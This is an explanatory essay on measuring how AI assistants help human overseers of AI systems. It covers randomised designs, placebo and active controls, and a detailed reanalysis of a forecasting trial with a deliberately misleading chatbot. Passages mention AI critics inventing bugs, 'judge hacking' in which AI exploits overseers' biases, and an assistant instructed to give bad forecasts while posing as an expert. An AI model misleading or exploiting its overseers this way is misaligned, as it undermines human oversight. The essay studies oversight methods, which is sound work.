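# Separating engagement effects from advice quality when measuring AI assistance to human overseers

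## What AI help for human judges is, and why accuracy may rise

In AI-assisted oversight, an AI helps a person judge the work of an AI system. The person, called the overseer, decides whether the system's output or behaviour is correct or acceptable. An overseer might be a contractor who rates chatbot answers for a developer, or an engineer who reviews AI-written code before it goes live. The AI that advises the overseer is called the assistant, and it may or may not be the same system that produced the output.

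Researchers usually test an assistant by comparing how many judgements overseers get right with and without it. A higher count with the assistant is encouraging but ambiguous, because some of the gain may come from using an assistant at all rather than from its advice. In one forecasting experiment, an assistant designed to give bad advice helped people nearly as much as a good one did. An experiment that cannot separate these two effects provides little evidence about whether the advice itself is useful.

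Overseers need help because their verdicts have large consequences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly, so a mistaken rating does more damage than letting one bad answer through. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the human rater as fast becoming the weak point in this process, because outputs are growing longer and more complex and people working under time pressure end up rewarding what looks good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions. Because no human can approve every step, it lists AI-assisted oversight as one form of human oversight, alongside approval checkpoints, monitoring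 and batch review.

This research field is called scalable oversight, and it develops methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean just getting through more cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the core idea of using the AI system itself to bring out the reasons for and against its output. For example, a person may never find a flaw in a hundred-page AI-written contract, but could judge it quickly once someone points to the lines.

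### Kinds of help

An overseer might have to decide whether an AI-written answer contains a factual error. Suppose the answer says the Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure until 1931, when the Empire State Building passed it. The claim reads well but is wrong, because the Chrysler Building had passed the tower in 1930. Without an assistant, the overseer has perhaps two minutes to check the answer using memory and a web browser.

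Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave overseers a task like this, using sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Their assistant splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotations, writes out its reasoning about each claim and gives a verdict. It can also display a confidence score. To calculate this, the researchers ran the model 50 times on the same sentence, discarded incorrectly formatted runs, and took the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the most common verdict. If all 50 runs are kept and 41 of them give the verdict "inaccurate", the score is 82%.

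This design is useful because researchers can separate the layers and show different ones to different groups of overseers. Overseers who see only evidence, such as a quotation that dates the Chrysler Building to 1930, have to make the judgment themselves. The word "inaccurate" on its own gives them nothing to check. If a score of 82% appears next to it, they can use the score to decide how far to trust the verdict, but they still have no reason for it.

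A critique is more specific because it names a flaw the overseer can verify, such as "the Chrysler Building came first." *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) was an early test of this, using AI-written critiques of summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained critic models at OpenAI to find faults in AI-written code. They also point out that a critic can invent a bug and lead a reviewer into a mistake the reviewer would otherwise have avoided.

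Help can also be a conversation. For example, the overseer might ask which building was tallest in 1930 and follow up on the reply. In a debate, the overseer gets two opposing cases. Jain and colleagues built a one-turn debate, with one complete write-up in favor of "accurate" and another in favor of "inaccurate".

Shi and colleagues adapted two further forms. In the first, the model offers three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the overseer picks one. They shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence, because a ranking or a high score encourages people to accept the top answer without checking it. The second form breaks the task into subtasks. The model fills in those on which it is confident, and the overseer can edit these and answers the rest. The model then assembles a final answer for the overseer to review.

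### Comparing assisted with unassisted overseers

Suppose a company lets its overseers switch an assistant on or off, and finds that those who switch it on make fewer mistakes. The assistant may be helping them, or careful people may be more likely to use it. The company's records can't show which explanation is right. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which makes 33 recommendations for such trials, treats random assignment as the only credible way to tell.

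If experimenters assign the assistant by chance to enough people, the groups with and without it will be alike on average in knowledge, carefulness and traits nobody measured. The overseers without the assistant are the control group. They judge the same items over the same period, and their score estimates what the assisted group would have scored alone. The experimenters also need items whose right answer they already know, so that they can mark each verdict right or wrong. The gain is the assisted group's score minus the control group's. If assisted overseers get 78 items right out of 100 and unassisted ones get 70, the gain is 8 percentage points. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, call the wider family of randomised experiments on what AI does for people "human uplift studies".

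Much of what affects both groups cancels out in that subtraction. Both groups know that researchers are watching them, improve with practice, make lucky guesses, and include people who already knew the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) records what judges believe before a debate starts, so that the debate isn't credited with their prior knowledge. Where there is a randomised control group, such a record is less essential, but it still makes the estimate more precise.

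Random assignment can establish that getting the assistant caused the 8 points, but not which part of getting it did so, because only the group with the assistant gets everything that comes with it. The advice may have contributed, but so may a new panel on the screen, more to read, the novelty, and the news that an AI is there to help. *Principles and Guidelines* warns about several of these, including better interface features bundled with the AI and the possibility that access to AI makes people more motivated.

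### Routes to a higher score

Accuracy can rise in at least six ways when overseers get an assistant. The tower sentence will do for all of them.

- Useful information: the overseer reads the quotation about the Chrysler Building, learns something new and marks the sentence wrong.
- Deference to a more accurate AI: the overseer sees the verdict "inaccurate" and copies it without evaluating it, which works because the assistant is usually right.
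- A second look: the overseer has settled on "accurate", but the assistant's panel opens, and on rereading the sentence before reading the panel the overseer notices the date.
- More time: getting through the assistant's text keeps the overseer on the item for three minutes instead of one, and in the extra two a doubt about 1931 surfaces.
- Greater effort: the overseer enjoys the new tool, takes the session more seriously and looks up the date instead of guessing.
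- The belief that one is being helped: an overseer who thinks a powerful AI is on hand feels more capable, and acts on a half-memory of the Chrysler Building that would otherwise have seemed too shaky to use.

Several of these can operate on the same item, and the distinctions between them are not sharp. A second look and more time are different, although an assistant will often bring both. An overseer can reread a sentence in four seconds, or spend four minutes on it without reconsidering anything. The list divides more clearly by whether the effect depends on the content of the advice, as it does for useful information and deference. A second look, extra time, greater effort and the belief in being helped could all raise accuracy even if the panel contained nothing of value about the Eiffel Tower.

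People who test medical software have worried about this for years. In a common design, a radiologist first reads a scan alone and then reads it again with software marks on the suspicious spots. The FDA, the US agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, cautions in its guidance on such software that this design may confuse the effect of the marks with that of the extra time. It also warns that readers may report too little on the unaided reading, perhaps because the aided one is still to come. This lowers the unaided score, which makes the software look better. Scores could drop in the same way among overseers in a control group who learn that others have an AI.

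Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024), in *Evaluating Interactive AI*, argue that advanced technology leads people to expect to do better, and that these expectations can distort studies of how people use AI.

### Why the route matters for oversight

How AI assistance improves ratings matters mainly because scalable oversight is meant to work for future models, not just to produce better ratings now. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind describes the hope that human supervision will scale with the ability of the models. For that to happen, the benefit of assistance has to grow as the AI becomes more capable.

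A gain in accuracy that comes from reflection may not grow as assistants become more knowledgeable. Suppose overseers go from 70 right out of 100 to 76 because the assistant makes them reread. A far more knowledgeable assistant that makes them reread just as often would also leave them at 76, because rereading only brings out what they can already work out. Rereading a question about the Chrysler Building won't help an overseer who has never heard of it. A better assistant might prompt better reflection by drawing attention to the right clause, but then part of the gain would come from the content of its advice. The six points are still worth having, though a developer could probably get them more cheaply with a checklist or a rule that every item gets two readings.

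When overseers defer to an assistant, their accuracy rises as the assistant improves, but they miss the errors they are there to catch. Suppose the assistant is right on 85 sentences out of 100. Unaided overseers are right on 70, made up of 64 of those 85 and 6 of the 15 that the assistant gets wrong. If they start copying every verdict, their score rises to 85, but they go from 6 right to none on the 15 sentences where the assistant is wrong. The developer could have had the same score by using the assistant without any overseers.

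Copying the assistant is hard to defend as a policy for oversight, whose purpose is to catch the AI when it goes wrong, even though copying is defensible on any single item because the assistant is the better judge on average. The policy is even harder to defend when the assistant is the system being judged or a closely related model, because a model that writes "1931" in a sentence may well label the sentence "accurate" when it checks it. Bridgers points out that a gain in overall accuracy can hide harm on the items where the AI is wrong. Shi and colleagues accordingly define separate probabilities that the human is right when the model is right and when the model is wrong. In the invented example, the second probability falls from 40% to zero while overall accuracy improves.

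Greater effort and the belief in being helped could also fade once the assistant becomes routine, to the extent that they depend on its novelty.

The remaining reason, useful information, has the best prospects because a more capable assistant can find better evidence and stronger objections. It also has a weakness, since the overseer must be able to tell a sound objection from an invented one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* discusses a failure called judge hacking, in which AI systems learn to exploit their human judges' prior beliefs and biases.

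### Placebo and active controls

Medicine has long had to separate the effect of a treatment's contents from the effect of receiving treatment. In a placebo-controlled trial, as described in FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), people are randomly assigned to the test drug or to an identical-looking treatment without the drug. The trial is usually blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor the staff know who has which. The placebo group controls for every influence except the drug's pharmacological action, including spontaneous recovery, investigators' expectations and patients' belief in the pill. Controlling for that belief is not the main benefit, according to the guidance. By analogy, a placebo assistant would look and behave like the real one but carry no information about the item being judged.

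"Active control" has two meanings. The FDA uses it for a group that receives a different active treatment, often one that doctors already know works. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* (Lutz, Offidani and colleagues, 2022) records another meaning from cognitive training research, where the control group does a similar activity that does not target the disorder and usually expects that it might help. *The design and evaluation of a health education control* describes much the same idea in clinical psychology, a "non-specific active control" that accounts for the general effects of taking part in a psychological treatment.

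Experiments on oversight need an active control in the sense used in training research and psychology, which is a group given a substitute activity or tool that keeps it as occupied as the assisted group. A passive control, which gets no substitute, cannot account for the expectation of benefit because its members know they are getting nothing.

A convincing placebo is harder to make for software than for a pill. Lutz and colleagues explain that a control stripped of everything that might help can lose credibility with participants, while one that keeps the structure and the engaging parts may itself do some good. An active control for the tower task has the same problem. A checklist might prompt the overseer to question the date, and a plain search box can be enough for the overseer to find the Chrysler Building.

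## The forecasting experiment in which a bad assistant helped

On 21 November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 1,152 online participants six forecasting questions about the end of that year and a chatbot to consult (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Some participants got a capable model instructed to forecast well. Others got the same model instructed to forecast badly and hide it. A third group got an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast at all. Participants with the capable model forecast about a quarter more accurately than the third group, whichever instructions the model had.

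Participants in the experiment made forecasts with an AI adviser; they did not oversee an AI. The strength of the evidence that poor advice can still help depends on the control group, the scoring and, to a surprising degree, a single question about bitcoin.

### Design

Every question had a numerical answer. Participants forecast the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average (an index of US transport shares), the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean in December, and bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power behind the currency). They also forecast the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on 31 December, the number of AI papers appearing on the arXiv preprint site in December, and the price of a dollar in roubles. None of the answers existed yet, so neither a person nor a model could look them up. Participants earned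 $5, and the most accurate had a chance of another $100.

Both versions of the capable assistant ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model. The good version was prompted to act as a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its instructions were to start from base rates (how such quantities have usually behaved), weigh the evidence on both sides and give a best estimate with a range around it.

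Schoenegger and colleagues prompted the bad assistant, which they call "noisy", to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and make forecasts "very different from any historical trend or expected value". They also told it to sound reasonable and try to convince people that it was a superforecaster. It had to give a number and an argument with every forecast, an instruction that turns out to be important.

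The control group used DaVinci-003, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, through a website that looked the same. The researchers reasoned that a chatbot about as good as the free ones then available made a stricter comparison than no chatbot. This gave the experiment an active control, so neither opening a chatbot nor being told that an AI would help can explain the gain. But participants may lose faith in an assistant that refuses to forecast, so the groups' expectations may not have stayed equal for long.

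The experiment lacks a group with no chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues list this among its limitations and say their data can't rule out that people forecast worse with AI assistants than alone, though they think this is unlikely.

Participants had to send their chatbot at least one message and could then use it as much as they liked, up to an undisclosed limit of 25 messages in the GPT-4-Turbo groups. The researchers then applied a preregistered rule and excluded 161 people who had failed an attention check or hadn't engaged with the chatbot, which left 991. This ensured that everyone in the analysis had used the assistant at least once. It also removed 14% of the sample after random assignment, and people willing to persist with a dull chatbot may differ from those willing to persist with a lively one.

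The score measures error, so lower is better. For each forecast, the researchers took the distance from the true value and capped the most extreme 5% of distances. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, which puts flights and roubles on a common scale, and then capped scores at three standard deviations. If the true number of flights is 100,000 and the control group's standard deviation is 60,000, a forecast of 130,000 scores 0.5. A participant's overall score is the average over the six questions.

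### The results and the bitcoin question

The control group's mean error was 0.89. People with the good assistant averaged 0.68 and people with the noisy one 0.64. *AI-augmented predictions*, the journal version (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), reports an improvement over the control group of between 24% and 28%. Mean error was 0.04 lower with the noisy assistant than with the good one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.11. That range extends from a very slight advantage for the good assistant to an advantage for the noisy one about half as large as the improvement from either assistant over the control group.

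This was not what the researchers had predicted. They expected both assistants to help and the good one to help more.

The first version of the paper breaks the errors down by question. Its averages are slightly lower than the final ones (0.82, 0.63 and 0.60) but are in the same order. The table lists these errors beside the assistants' own forecasts, which the researchers obtained by asking each assistant each question directly.

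| Question | Control group | Good-assistant group | Noisy-assistant group | Good assistant's own forecast | Noisy assistant's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transport share index | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 6% too low | 13% too high |
| 2. Migrant arrivals | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 20% too high | 471% too high |
| 3. Bitcoin hash rate | 1.92 | 2.02 | 1.41 | 49% too low | 57% too high |
| 4. Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4% too low | 46% too high |
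| 5. AI papers | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 55% too low | 322% too high |
| 6. Roubles per dollar | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 15% too low | 70% too high |

The noisy-assistant group did better on the share index, the hash rate and the flights, and the good-assistant group did better on the other three questions. On the rouble question, the noisy-assistant group did worse than the control group. The two assistant groups' averages are nearly tied because large differences in both directions happen to cancel.

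This result depends heavily on the hash-rate question, which supplies 2.02 of the 3.77 points of error that the good-assistant group accumulated over all six questions. Without it, the final version's mean errors are 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the noisy one, which is the ranking the researchers had expected. A recalculation from the table shows that dropping the share index instead leaves the two assistants level to within rounding, and dropping any of the other four questions leaves the noisy assistant with the lower error.

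Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the bitcoin question went wrong because many participants confused the hash rate with the price. In late 2023 a bitcoin cost roughly 40,000 dollars, while the hash rate, in the terahashes per second that the question asked for, was in the hundreds of millions. The median answer in the noisy group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, and people in that group were less than half as likely to give a number that could have been a dollar price. Some participants may also have made a unit error, though this is a guess that the chat logs could test. Hash rates are often given in exahashes, each worth a million terahashes, so anyone who copied "450" from an assistant without converting it would have been off by a factor of a million.

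The noisy assistant's own forecast for the hash rate was no better than the good assistant's. It was too high, as were its forecasts on the other five questions. But people commonly answered far too low on the hash rate, so the noisy assistant's high forecast pushed them in the right direction.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the question in. The researchers had committed to analysing all six, looked for an outlier only after seeing a result that surprised them, and describe the exclusion as exploratory. The case for leaving it out is that there is a specific sign of misunderstanding, unrelated to the quality of the advice. I would not put much weight on either ranking, because six questions are too few. The confidence interval around the 0.04 doesn't address this, because it accounts for variation in the people sampled but not in the questions.

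The researchers also took each group's median for each question, as a simple stand-in for the group's forecast as a crowd, and averaged over the questions. Removing the bitcoin question changes the order of the groups even more with this measure.

| Error score | Control group | Good-assistant group | Noisy-assistant group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Mean, without the hash rate | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
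| Median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Median, without the hash rate | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the noisy group has the lowest median error. Without the bitcoin question, it has the highest, nearly double the control group's, although its mean error is well below the control group's. On those five questions, the noisy assistant seems to have lowered the average error while making the typical answer worse.

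### Four explanations

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people with a bad adviser did so well because they could go back and forth with a strong model that was willing to discuss numbers, which may provide "induced deliberation". They did not test this explanation, and there are at least three others. The bad advice may have contained useful information, the control model may have been a poor baseline, or the whole result may be an artifact of the bitcoin question.

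The accident explains only part of the result. It explains why the noisy assistant matched the good one, but with the bitcoin question excluded, the noisy group still beats the control group on the mean by 0.20, compared with 0.27 for the good assistant's group. That is about three quarters of the good assistant's gain, even though the noisy assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question.

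The weak control model is a more serious problem. GPT-4-Turbo was larger and more fluent than DaVinci-003, had more knowledge, and would give a number. The gap between the control group and the other two reflects all of these differences. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their result as a combination of the model's reasoning ability and its readiness to reason about quantities. If DaVinci-003 also confused people or gave them false facts, the control score is worse than an unaided score would have been, and both gains look larger than they are. A version of GPT-4-Turbo that discussed the questions but never mentioned a number would have been a much better comparison.

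However, the control model's weakness doesn't show what the strong model contributed. Conversation with the strong model may have helped people deliberate, or its numbers may still have contained useful information.

Extra deliberation is a plausible explanation for the improvement. Someone who reads a confident argument for a silly number may work out why it is silly. A long chat about migration in winter could bring seasonal patterns to mind even if the chatbot got them wrong. The control group also had a chatbot, but people probably have less to say to one that won't forecast, so the two capable assistants may well have prompted more thought. The number of messages and the time spent per question would give some indication of whether they did.

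The bad advice may still have been informative because most people know so little about these quantities. Few could say whether 10,000 or a million commercial flights operate in a day. An adviser who is 46% too high on that question is a bad forecaster, but still tells people roughly where the answer lies. The assistant was told to include a number in every forecast, so participants who asked for a forecast were certain to get this kind of help.

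A small invented example shows what such help does to the scores. Let the true value be 100. Nine people guess 110 and the tenth, who has no idea, guesses 1,000. All ten then read advice that says 146. How far will they move? *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* gives a rough answer. In that experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and revised. Their final forecasts put a weight of 0.55 on advice from a personal AI, which is to say that they moved a little over half of the way towards it. (A different way of averaging gives 0.41, and the example comes out the same way with either.)

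With a weight of 0.55, the nine sensible people move from 110 to about 130, so their error grows from 10 to 30. The tenth moves from 1,000 to about 530, so that person's error shrinks from 900 to 430. The mean error of the ten falls from 99 to 70, while the median error triples. On the five questions without bitcoin, the noisy group likewise had a lower mean error than the control group but a higher median error.

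One observation by Schoenegger and colleagues closely fits this argument, though they do not make the argument themselves. They note under a plot of the individual questions that most of the noisy group's advantage came from having fewer answers at the error cap, which means that the assistant's users were less often wildly wrong.

The per-question table also hints at what caused the noisy group's gain, though this reading again goes beyond the paper. If deliberation caused it, the gain shouldn't depend much on how wrong the assistant was. But the gains over the control group were 0.35, 0.36 and 0.51 on the three questions where the noisy assistant's own forecast missed by less than 60%, and 0.20, 0.02 and −0.10 on the three where it missed by more. Random ordering would produce a split this clean one time in twenty, and I know of nobody who predicted it beforehand, so it is only weak evidence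 that the content of the assistant's answers mattered.

The comparison between the two assistants points the other way. If everyone had copied their assistant's forecast for the number of flights, the noisy group's error would have been about twelve times the good-assistant group's, but it was a fifth of that group's error. On the share index, copying would have made the noisy group's error more than double the other group's, but it was about a third lower. Either people weren't copying or they saw different forecasts from the ones in the table. The second explanation is plausible because both assistants ran at a setting that makes answers vary from chat to chat, and participants asked in their own words. The researchers read chat logs and found both models giving forecasts and discussing them as intended. But the forecasts in the table are a check on the assistants and don't measure how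 bad the advice participants received was.

If the assistants helped mainly by filling gaps in knowledge, weaker forecasters should have gained more than stronger ones. The researchers predicted this too, but they found no difference, which also counts against the information explanation. However, their measure of skill was limited. It used only three short questions, about petrol prices, earthquakes and the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and participants' guesses at how others would answer them. A good score tells us little about whether someone has the specialist knowledge that an assistant might supply, such as what a hash rate is.

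I think the useful information left in the assistant's advice explains more of the noisy group's gain than deliberation does, mainly because the results differed between means and medians. Deliberation could have produced some of the same pattern, since talking a question through might also stop people from giving an absurd answer. The noisy assistant was deliberately made worse, but it wasn't a placebo, so the group's gain can't be treated as the effect of using an assistant apart from its advice.

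This also limits what carries over to oversight. An overseer who marks a sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate" can't get an order of magnitude wrong, so a wrong verdict can't bring them closer to the truth in the way that 146 brings someone closer to 100. The argument for a wrong verdict might still help, for example if it includes a relevant date.

### Later trials of AI-assisted forecasting

Nobody appears to have rerun the comparison with more questions. Several later studies bear on parts of it.

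*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports the pilot that comes closest to testing deliberation. Teams of three forecast yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, and each member entered a probability. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen had access to one of four language models. Ming scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, multiplied here by 100. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 25.

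People in the unaided teams scored 14.7 (lower is better), and the models on their own averaged 5.5. Ming sorted the people who had a model into three types after seeing how they worked. Those who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4, those who used it to confirm a guess they had already made scored 31.7, and those who reasoned back and forth with it scored 3.8. The types are not comparable groups, because those who reasoned with the model were also more curious and more intellectually humble to begin with. Weighting the three types by their numbers (24, 9 and 9) gives an average of about 13.6 for everybody with a model, only about one point better than having none and far worse than the models alone.

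Ming also ran a separate pool of 30 people with a model she calls "Socratic", which withheld answers and prompted people to reason, so it offered almost nothing but deliberation. People of the type who would otherwise have copied answers scored 14.9 with it, no better than the unaided teams. For them at least, the answers had provided the help. A larger share of this pool reasoned back and forth with the model (30% against 21%), but each percentage represents only nine people. The result is weak evidence against a benefit from deliberation, because the Socratic pool was not part of the main comparison, its model was a version of the weakest of the four, and its users rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10.

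*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) compared consulting ChatGPT with talking to peers. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then did one or the other. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and improved. Both groups had a chance to reconsider, so a second look can't explain the difference between them, and the direction in which the conversation pushed people must have mattered. But this was a single share price. If Nvidia had risen further, the optimists would have looked accurate, much as the noisy assistant did on bitcoin because it happened to overshoot.

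*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no sign that language models' errors have spread to human forecasts on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast world events. Metaculus forecasters are experienced and care about calibration, so they don't represent a paid online sample well. The study also compared forecasts without assigning anyone to use AI. It recommends a randomised trial in which some forecasters get AI help and others get none.

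### What stronger models would change

In 2023, even an assistant set up to help did not give very good advice. Schoenegger and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which GPT-4, forecasting alone, did no better than answering 50% to every question. AI systems have since improved, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark.

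Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions. It also suspects that some systems rely on prediction-market prices. The objection about dates applies less to Metaculus, which runs new contests between people and bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within what chance could produce. The margin in the second quarter of 2025 was 20 points per question.

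With assistants this good, a rerun of the 2023 experiment should find a wider gap between good and bad advice, because an ordinary participant who copied the good assistant would forecast at close to a professional level. But participants may not copy it. In Ming's pilot, even those who mostly adopted the model's answers had nearly twice the models' error.

The bad assistant would also be different, because a current model with web access can look up today's hash rate before exaggerating it. Unless its instructions forbid this, even its worst forecasts would tend to start from the right order of magnitude, so its bad advice would contain more information than in 2023. The original reason for choosing DaVinci-003 was that a control group should have something like the free chatbots people already use. Today, that would mean giving the control group a fairly strong forecaster.

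## Deciding what to measure and which groups to compare

The forecasting experiment would have needed two more groups to measure how much people gained from having an assistant and how much they gained from its advice. One group would have had no chatbot, and the other would have had an equally fluent chatbot that said nothing useful. Experiments on overseers need the same two groups.

### Three effects and how they add up

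Suppose an overseer has to check 100 sentences for factual errors. Her score depends on the help she gets, so she has several possible scores, which statisticians call potential outcomes. Y(none) is the share she would get right alone, Y(good) is the share with the real assistant, and Y(placebo) is the share with a placebo assistant. The experimenters will see only one of these scores, but under random assignment, each group's average score estimates what everyone would have averaged with that kind of help.

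The three effects are differences between those averages:

- total effect = average Y(good) − average Y(none)
- engagement effect = average Y(placebo) − average Y(none)
- content effect = average Y(good) − average Y(placebo)

The engagement and content effects add up to the total effect, because the placebo score cancels out:

good − none = (good − placebo) + (placebo − none)

Suppose overseers average 60% alone, 66% with the placebo and 70% with the good assistant. The total effect is 10 points, of which engagement accounts for 6 and the content of the advice for 4. A company that compared only the good assistant with no help would credit the advice with all 10 points.

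The sum works whatever the middle group receives, but it separates content from engagement only if the placebo differs from the real assistant in its information alone. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) discusses a case with the same structure. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in a cigarette cause them by other routes. Researchers could study the effect of the other toxins by assigning some people to nicotine-free cigarettes and others to none. They would not have to hold smokers' blood pressure fixed, which is hard to define in practice. Similarly, an experimenter creates a placebo assistant by removing the information and leaving the rest.

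Researchers can also split the total in the opposite order, as Robins and colleagues show for direct and indirect effects in general. This requires a fourth group that gets the information without an assistant, with the quotation dating the Chrysler Building to 1930 appearing under the sentence about the Eiffel Tower as part of the task. If this group scores 65%, the information is worth 5 points to people without an assistant, and the assistant then adds another 5. But the same information was worth only 4 points to people who already had the placebo. Both figures are correct, and they differ because either rereading or the quotation alone would have been enough for some overseers to catch the error. The 4-point figure is usually more useful, since in practice overseers will get the advice through an assistant.

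### When good advice makes people think harder

A good assistant can also change how much people engage. An overseer who reads that the Chrysler Building came first may go back to the sentence for another two minutes, which she wouldn't have done after reading empty advice. Subtracting the placebo group's accuracy from the good-assistant group's counts any accuracy she gains in those two minutes as an effect of the advice's content.

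That way of counting is defensible, because she would not have gone back without the information. But the 4 points could then come entirely from facts learned, or 1 point could come from facts and 3 from the extra thought they prompted. Likewise, the 6 points of engagement are the effect of an empty assistant, and overseers may engage much more with the real one.

To divide the 4 points further, experimenters would need to know how overseers would score if they had the good advice but thought only as long as they would have with the placebo. No trial can measure this, because experimenters would have to time a person with the placebo and then give the same person the good assistant on the same sentences, while those sentences were still new to them. Robins and colleagues call such a quantity "cross-world" because it combines what happens to one person under two different treatments.

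Experimenters can fix the time. If every screen locks for three minutes and then closes, the good and placebo groups spend equally long on each sentence, and the difference between their results is the effect of content at three minutes. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) cautions that this effect makes sense only if it is meaningful to fix the intermediate step, here time, and that this is doubtful when different ways of changing that step have different consequences. Three minutes in front of a locked screen may well be less useful than three minutes that an interested person chose to spend. Fixing the time and removing the information therefore measure different effects, and one result cannot be substituted for the other.

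Some treatments can't be split into parts that each work through a different pathway. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) gives the example of knee surgery. The quality of the artificial knee and the quality of the surgeon are clearly separate components, but both probably affect how fast the patient walks afterwards, so changing one of them can't isolate the part of the benefit that comes through walking speed. Information and engagement are hard to separate for a similar reason.

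A dull placebo distorts the result too. If overseers realise after ten sentences that the panel is useless and stop trying, the placebo group might score 62% instead of 66%. The content effect would then appear to be 8 points instead of 4 because the placebo group was bored.

### Seven comparison groups

The table lists the groups an experimenter could compare with the good-assistant group, ordered roughly from least to most similar to it.

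| Comparison group | What it holds constant | What could still explain a gap |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The items, the instructions, the pay and being in a study | Everything that comes with an assistant |
| A second look with equal time | Also the time on each item and the chance to change a verdict | Belief in being helped, having something to respond to, information |
| Written reflection | Also some of the effort of working through reasons | Belief in being helped, reading someone else's text, information |
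| An unrelated conversation with an AI | Time, typing and the novelty of a chatbot | Thinking about the item, belief that the chat bears on it, information |
| A placebo assistant | Interface, amount of text, attention to the item and, if it convinces, belief in being helped | Information, and the extra thought that information prompts |
| A degraded assistant | The same as the placebo | Only the difference in quality between the two sets of advice |
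| A misleading assistant | The same as the placebo, while overseers still trust it | The benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, added together |

The groups' scores need not rise in this order. Writing out reasons is hard work, so people who do it may well outscore people who chat with an empty assistant.

Including a group with no help is inexpensive and lets a developer test whether the whole package works. But people in that group may know they are going without the assistant. Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009), in *The Selection and Design of Control Conditions for Randomized Controlled Trials*, report that psychotherapy patients on a waiting list improve less than similar people whom researchers only observe. Patients who expect treatment later may not seek help elsewhere. Overseers who expect to get the assistant in the next session could similarly put in less effort.

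The second-look group has to answer as many times as the assisted group. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize they would give to charity. Those who got advice from ChatGPT or another person stated a preference, had the conversation and then made a final decision, while those without advice decided only once. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave, but if it had, the difference could have come from the advice or from the chance to decide again. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking every group for a first and a final verdict, and by giving the control group about as long between the two as the assisted group takes.

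If overseers in the running example score 64% with a second look, the 10 points split further. Four come from extra time and another reading, 2 from whatever else the placebo provides, and 4 from the content of the advice. The 2 points are a net effect, and might combine a 5-point gain from believing they are being helped with a 3-point loss from the distraction of a chat window. Separating those two effects would require groups that differ in what people expect.

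Written reflection takes more effort than a pause because overseers must write down reasons for and against their verdict. If they do as well as the good-assistant group, the developer has found a way to reach the same accuracy with fewer resources. This result wouldn't show that the assistant works by prompting reflection, since two methods can produce the same score in different ways.

Studies of AI persuasion have often used an unrelated conversation as the control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in. Some then discussed it over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds, while the others had a similar conversation with it about a neutral topic. Belief in the theory fell by 21% in the first group and 1% in the second, and in a repeat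 of the study it fell by 19% and 3%. Chatting with an AI and then rating the belief again evidently did very little by themselves to reduce belief.

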